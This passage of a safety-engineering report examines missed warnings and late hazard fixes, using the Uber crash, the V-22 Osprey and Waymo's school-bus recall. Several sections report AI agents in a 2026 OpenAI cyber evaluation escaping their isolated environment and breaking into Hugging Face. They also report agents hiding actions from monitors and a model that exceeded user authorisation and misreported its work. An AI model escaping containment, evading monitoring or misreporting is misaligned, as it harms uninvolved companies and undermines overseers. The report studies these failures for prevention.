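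One boat stopped unexpectedly before the July collision, which gave a short warning. The safest response at that point would normally be to halt every other boat nearby before trying to repair the stopped one. Neither Reuters nor The Maritime Executive reports whether anyone tried this, or how much time they would have had.

The June accident also happened while the crew was moving the drone into position, when people may not think the test has started. The port company faces the same risk whenever somebody tows its truck, charges it or works on its cameras. The key that locks the drive while workers connect hoses should be out of the truck at those times too.

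### A cyber evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its AI models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models worked as agents in an environment that OpenAI had built to keep them off the internet and out of its internal systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its released products to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

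OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes several warnings that came before anyone at the company knew about the break-in:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the message board or its importance |
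| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in the cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | The agents had overloaded a shared internal service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and closed the weaknesses they knew about |
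| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the intrusion had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | They stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, one day after the restart, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

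The harm fell on companies that had not agreed to take part, though nobody was physically injured. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also got into an account at a second outside service and an application belonging to a customer of a third.

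The size of the group makes it more surprising that nobody noticed. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which some 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the evaluation.

Another sign was which tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed. Some tasks may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up, especially those with the largest allowance for reasoning. Someone watching for runs that lasted far longer than usual might have found the trouble without knowing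 how the agents communicated. An automatic limit on the effort per task would have ended some of those runs.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of what staff knew and decided in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

Other AI companies have had similar failures. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic said that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Meta said the same about its models, according to Axios. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones.

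### Which warnings people could have used

Investigators can easily find warnings after an accident because they know what to look for. A warning was usable at the time only if someone saw it before the harm, could recognize the danger from it without knowing what would happen next, and could stop the test or reach someone who could.

| Warning | Did anyone see it in time? | Did it point to the danger? | Usable at the time? |
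| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber operators using phones | Yes, in 18 cases | Yes, since the operator was the main safeguard | Yes |
| Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks | Yes, the operators did | Yes, to anyone who also knew how the software predicted pedestrians' paths | Yes, if operators and engineers compared notes |
| The Tempe operator looking down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap | No, although a camera recorded it | Yes | Only with someone or something checking the video live |
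| 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars | Yes | Barely, since another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them | No |
| A drone boat's engine starting under tow | Yes | Yes, if the fault lay in how the boats received commands | Probably, though it might not have prevented the July collision |
| OpenAI's agents sending messages and reaching the internet in May | Yes, one team did | Yes | Yes, if the news reached the people in charge of the evaluation |
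| The alert of 27 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The compromised service on 5 July | Yes | Yes | Yes, and OpenAI acted on part of it |
| A rise in unauthorised messages during training | No, investigators found it later with better monitoring | Yes | No |

In hindsight, Uber's 37 incidents can look like a stronger warning than they were. Most were rear-end collisions caused by other vehicles, and two were cases of vandalism, so they gave Uber little reason to expect that its car would fail to brake for a pedestrian. But the 18 phone violations gave Uber reason, before anybody died, to expect an inattentive operator.

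Several of the usable warnings were split between groups. Uber's operators knew that people crossed anywhere, and its engineers knew that the software wasn't built to account for it. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board in May, and the responders on 27 June had traced activity to it, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it. A single log that everyone on a test can read and add to would take little effort and would make it possible for someone to connect such warnings, though it would not guarantee that anyone does.

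The decision of 27 June is the hardest to judge. A cyber evaluation is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, so alarms during one are not surprising. The on-call staff may have dealt with many similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, and an outsider would need to know how many before calling the decision careless. As far as the staff knew, the activity was also confined to OpenAI's own research systems.

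Even so, the case for a pause looks stronger. The responders had already traced the alert to the agents and found them using a shared service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, neither of which was part of the task. Knowing where the alarm came from didn't make it harmless, because the behavior that triggered it was itself a reason for concern.

The restart on 7 July seems to have been a more serious mistake than the decision not to stop in June, because by then OpenAI had evidence that someone had taken control of an internal service. In those two days, its staff closed the routes they had found, but the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for other routes. The port company would make much the same mistake if its truck drove through a gap in a fence and the crew repaired the fence without asking why the truck had left its lane.

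### Stopping and restarting on the day

A crew doesn't have to be confident that something is wrong before it pauses. Suppose, for illustration, that a day's pause costs the port company $10,000 and an accident would cost $20 million. The pause pays for itself if it has more than a one in 2,000 chance of preventing the accident. Forty such pauses a year would cost $400,000, and would be worth it if they prevented one accident every 50 years.

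The arithmetic doesn't help much if the person who sees the problem will be blamed for the lost day. The test director could make pauses easier by agreeing beforehand that nobody has to justify a pause, and by asking people at the end of each shift what surprised them, starting with the most junior. It also helps to have one person who only watches. Uber's lone operator had to watch the road and record events on a tablet, and a supervisor with two jobs can neglect one without noticing.

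Somebody should watch the supervisor as well. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and reports it to a manager. If that system had been in place in March 2018, it might have chimed when the driver looked away for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap, more than 20 minutes before the crash.

Before restarting, the crew should be able to explain what caused the surprise, why the repair fixes the cause and not just one symptom, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. If they can't, they can still run the truck with less authority, for example in shadow mode, while they investigate. OpenAI could perhaps have restarted on 7 July with only the tasks its models had solved before, leaving out the 198 they hadn't.

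People outside the test also need a way to stop it. Any worker in the port can halt the truck, but Hugging Face had no way to stop the test, and its staff spent days investigating an attacker they couldn't identify. A team that tests agents should list the outside companies its agents might reach, monitor for contact with them, and publish a phone number answered, even at night, by someone who can shut the test down.

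## Deciding what to do with a hazard found late

Once the port company has stopped its truck and read the logs, it has to decide what to do about the crouching hazard. The best remedy may now be hard to afford, even though the company could easily have paid for it a year earlier.

### The order of preference

US military programmes use a safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, that ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, from a reference website on US defence purchasing, quotes its main rule. A team should eliminate the hazard if possible, and otherwise reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance".

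The next table applies the standard's five options to the port truck. The figures are invented and in thousands of dollars. They are based on 12 trucks, ten years of operation and a cost of $20 million per accident. Each total is the cost of the fix plus the expected cost of accidents.

| Option | Cost of the fix, if chosen in requirements | Cost of the fix, with 12 trucks in operation | Remaining chance of an accident per year | Total, early | Total, late |
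| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the hazard by design: automatic couplers, so that nobody enters the gap | 200 | 1,800 | 0.02% | 240 | 1,840 |
| Reduce it by design: a low-mounted sensor | 20 | 500 | 0.5% | 1,020 | 1,500 |
| Add a safety device: brakes that stay on until the worker presses a button outside the gap | 15 | 250 | 0.8% | 1,615 | 1,850 |
| Add a warning: a horn and a flashing light before the truck moves | 5 | 50 | 3% | 6,005 | 6,050 |
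| Rely on procedures and training | 100 | 100 | 5% | 10,100 | 10,100 |

Automatic couplers protect even a worker who is tired, new or in a hurry. A horn helps only if the worker hears it and has time to get out, and training only if they remember it at every coupling. For hazards that could kill, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone.

The company has two other choices. It can accept the risk and run the trucks as they are, which at an assumed 10% chance of an accident per year would cost $20 million over the ten years. Or it can cancel the project, which removes the hazard, but the port then goes back to tractors with human drivers, who also have accidents.

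### Why lateness pushes a team down the list

The couplers have by far the lowest total cost in the requirements phase, but the sensor has the lowest once 12 trucks are in operation. The couplers still work just as well, but their price has risen by $1.6 million and the sensor's by only $480,000. The company can defend choosing the sensor on these figures, although doing so raises the chance of a serious accident over the ten years from 0.2% to about 5%.

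Managers who compare only the prices of the fixes will choose one further down the list. The horn costs $450,000 less than the sensor but adds $5 million in expected accident costs. It is also attractive late in a project because a mechanic can fit it in a morning, and nobody has to revise the drawings or explain a delay to the customer.

To check whether cost determined its decision, the team can ask which option it would have picked if it had known of the hazard at the start. If it would have picked a different one, the late discovery changed the decision. That may be acceptable, since the standard allows for cost and schedule, but the team should record the better option it rejected and what it would have cost. The team should also be suspicious if its risk estimate falls in the week after the quote for the couplers arrives, with no new test results, or if someone changes a requirement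 to match what the machine can already do.

### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off and lands like a helicopter but tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Any rotor can lose lift if it descends quickly with little forward speed, because it sinks into its own disturbed air. Pilots call this vortex ring state. The V-22 has a rotor on each side, so it can roll over if only one of them loses lift.

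The programme had planned to investigate this. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), it originally planned to test the aircraft's flying qualities under 103 conditions. It cut these to 49 to reduce costs and get back on schedule, and its pilots flew only 33. The 16 untested conditions were at airspeeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavy aircraft. The programme also proposed using simulators more, but the team that evaluated the aircraft reported that the contractor's simulator did not reproduce the loss of control.

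On 8 April 2000, a V-22 descended too fast while landing at Marana, Arizona, lost lift on one side and crashed, killing all 19 Marines on board. Investigators attributed the crash to pilot error. According to a FlightGlobal report by Lewis, the flight manual limited the descent rate to 800 feet per minute at about 40 knots, and the pilots had far exceeded it. A Marine Corps source told Lewis that such conditions were outside the safe limits of any aircraft.

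That defence has some merit, because no designer can remove vortex ring state from an aircraft that lands on rotors, and limiting the rate of descent is a normal way to handle it. But a limit is a procedure, the last option on the list, and it depends on pilots knowing how close they are to the limit and what happens if they exceed it. The Marines' own investigator found that the manual and the ground training gave too little warning of the consequences. He was also troubled by how "easy" it had been to produce the conditions for uncontrolled flight.

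In the missing tests, test pilots would have flown slowly with a heavy load, with the danger in mind, before a crew encountered that danger with passengers on board. Nobody can show that this would have saved the 19 Marines, because the limit was already in the manual and the tests might only have confirmed it.

GAO describes other signs that the programme was adjusting its standards to meet its schedule. Before the operational evaluation, in which military crews try out an aircraft in realistic missions, managers requested 21 waivers, 11 of them for serious deficiencies found in earlier tests. The programme also reduced the number of critical questions about the aircraft's effectiveness from seven to four and relaxed the required take-off distance on land from 500 feet to 3,000. Some of these changes may have been sensible, but GAO found that, even after the crash, the Pentagon had been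 planning to decide on full production without knowing whether the design would work as required. Further tests of rapid descent were not due to finish until 2002.

A second V-22 crashed in December 2000 after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, killing four more Marines. The Secretary of Defense postponed the production decision, and a review panel recommended using the planned descent tests to update the limits, the procedures and the pilots' manual. Pilots then tested rapid descents at a safe height. The programme kept a limit on descent at low speed and added a cockpit warning for pilots who exceed it. It still relied on the last two options on the list, but it now understood the danger much better.

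### From the finding to a signed decision

The V-22 programme did much of this work after people had died. For the port truck, the work would go in this order:

1. Reproduce the hazard safely, for example with a dummy on a closed lane. Until the team understands it, the trucks should run only where it can't occur.
2. Find the cause, and check it by removing it. The hazard should disappear, and it should return when the team puts the cause back.
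3. Look for other hazards with the same cause. If the AI model missed the worker because its training pictures showed only people standing up, it may also miss someone who has fallen.
4. Compare the options on remaining risk and full cost.
5. Retest the fix, along with everything the fix could have changed.
6. Record what risk remains and who accepted it.

For the fourth step, the military standard requires an estimate of how much each option would reduce the risk, according to AcqNotes' *System Safety*. The team must record the estimates in a hazard tracking system, a running record of every hazard and its status. The system keeps the rejected options as well as the chosen one, so a reviewer can later see whether anyone seriously considered the couplers.

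How long the fifth step takes depends on how rare the hazard was. By the rule of three, the team needs about 30 clean couplings if the truck moved wrongly in one coupling in ten before the repair, but about 3,000 if it moved wrongly in one in 1,000. For a rare hazard, the team would do better to recreate the exact circumstances of the original event, as long as it also tests under ordinary circumstances.

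The last step, accepting the risk, can easily become a formality. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* explains that in US military programmes, separate Pentagon instructions define who may accept a risk. The larger the risk, the more senior that official has to be. The port company could require its chief executive's signature for anything that might kill someone, and ask the workers' representative to agree, since the workers are the ones in danger. The acceptance should also have an expiry date, because a risk the company accepted for 12 trucks may be too high for 100.

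### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. All US states require drivers to stop for these buses in most cases, because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could determine that a car stopped for a bus was blocking it, and make the car drive on. The danger came from combining the old feature with the new predictions, each of which may have worked properly on its own, so a team has to retest more than the part it has changed.

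Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and the company installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo owned every car, so it did not have to wait for individual owners to bring them to a garage. When Waymo filed the formal recall in December, after the update was in place, it had received 12 citations and knew of no collisions.

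This was close to the best case for a late fix. The update cost little to distribute, and it removed a cause of the hazard from the design instead of adding a warning. The evidence on whether it worked is less encouraging.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo taxis. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district's lawyer wrote that five of them came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Those five passes show the danger of announcing a repair before it is complete. They are only weak evidence against the fix itself, because 5 November was the first day of the rollout and some of the cars may still have had the old software.

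On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

The November update could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a remote assistant then gave it the wrong answer. The hazard, a car passing a stopped school bus, had at least two causes, and Waymo's recall dealt with one. A team that had listed the ways a car could pass a bus might have asked what would happen if the remote assistant was wrong. One remedy would be to keep the car stopped whenever its sensors still detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers.

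In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Opening a review does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

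It is hard to judge the rate from "most" without the total and the dates. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 20 in the next 27 weeks of school. Two thirds of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by a third. That would still be a poor result for a repair meant to remove the problem.

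Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The improvements may be real, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The number of passes per 1,000 meetings with a stopped bus would be much better evidence. Waymo could probably calculate this rate, because its cars record what they meet.

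### Limiting the cars while the fix is uncertain

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to take a simpler measure and stop running its cars when children travel to and from school. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said that Waymo refused its request, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*.

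Waymo had an argument for keeping its cars on the road. Its chief safety officer said that they had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a company figure quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If its passengers had switched to ordinary taxis, pedestrians might have been in more danger overall. Human drivers also break the rules around school buses. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and only one was a Waymo.

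The argument is stronger against suspending the whole fleet than against the district's request, which covered only a few hours on school days. An average over all driving also can't show how the cars behave around stopped school buses, where they had a known fault. But Waymo believed by late November that it had repaired that fault, and if a company stopped its cars after every repair, they would seldom run.

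Waymo did limit its cars for two later faults. NHTSA (2026) describes a defect that could make a car slow down and then drive into floodwater on a faster road. Before it had a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. Waymo also found that its cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, so it changed where they could operate. That defect affected up to 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026).

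The construction-zone defect resembles the school-bus defect because in both cases the software prioritized one reasonable goal over a more important one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the construction-zone defect partly to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Finding other hazards with the same cause would therefore require checking every situation in which the software weighs one goal against another, not just those involving school buses. That is a very large search, so it would be unfair to assume that Waymo could have found the second defect just by studying the first.

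### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI faced a similar choice after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It could keep working while it repaired its defences, or stop.

OpenAI says that it immediately paused runs in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code. In August it announced that for two weeks it had also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on models meant for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, along with much of its cyber research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

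A pause limits the damage while people work on a hazard, but its value depends on what they change. On 20 September, an agent in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had designed its environment to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The usefulness of a warning depends on how people respond, and here the agent had far more time after the alert than before it.

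OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. This time, before restarting, it searched for other ways out by having teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and escaped to the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

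The exercise is a good example of looking for further hazards with the same cause. It also helped people outside the company, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the source code in February without realising that the error was a security problem, and had not released a new version.

The Tribune quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitoring detecting them. Harder routes may remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier in the year, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified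 this.

Under the military standard, stronger isolation is a safety device and monitoring is a warning. Removing the hazard by design would mean training a model that doesn't try to get out. OpenAI may well be working on that too, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee it, so these safeguards have to be good enough to hold a model that does try.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

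The new model was less likely to give up when a task became hard, which users would welcome. But a model that keeps going is also more likely to continue when it should ask for permission. This made OpenAI's decision harder, because training the model to stop more often might undo the improvement.

Instead of shelving the model, OpenAI could have required the user's approval before every risky action (a safety device) or told users to check the model's reports (a procedure). The procedure would have been a poor choice, because the defect was that the reports could be wrong. Shelving the model also hurt OpenAI less than it would hurt a company with one product, since customers could keep using the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

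The decision protects customers but not necessarily anyone else. The July and September incidents both happened inside OpenAI's research systems, with unreleased models. OpenAI says the September model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but a shelved model can do similar damage if staff keep using it for research, so the company would need to decide separately how much access to give it. OpenAI has also published too little about the tests for an outsider to judge how far the model fell short.

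### When to accept a late hazard

Delay can hurt people too. At a 2001 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, the V-22 was described as the replacement for a helicopter fleet more than 30 years old. During the delay, Marines kept flying the old helicopters, which had their own risks. OpenAI says that its new security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so on its view a long pause could delay protection as well as danger. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making that argument, though it may still be right.

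The port company can include the risk of waiting in its comparison. Suppose that tractors with human drivers cause a serious accident in the yard in 30% of years, and the driverless trucks with the crouching hazard would cause one in 10%. If fitting the sensors takes six months, keeping the tractors for that time makes an accident about ten percentage points more likely than running the trucks unrepaired. The company could instead send the trucks only to trailers that nobody couples by hand while it fits the sensors. If that lowers the chance of an accident to 2% a year, the company gets most of the trucks' benefit immediately.

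Some hazards aren't worth repairing. If a fault in the truck had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $20 million accident each year, the expected loss over ten years would be $2,000. Spending $500,000 to fix it would be a poor use of money that could light the yard better or separate the walkways from the lanes. The fix might also introduce a new fault. But the team should check the evidence that the chance is so small.

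Operating limits can also be a permanent solution. A truck that works only by day, in one lane, may do everything the port needs. But if the limit starts to cost money, for example because the port wants night shifts, somebody will propose lifting it on the grounds that the trucks have run for two years without hurting anyone. Those two years of daytime work won't show whether the trucks are safe in the dark. The record should state which hazard each limit controls and what tests the truck must pass before anyone lifts the limit.
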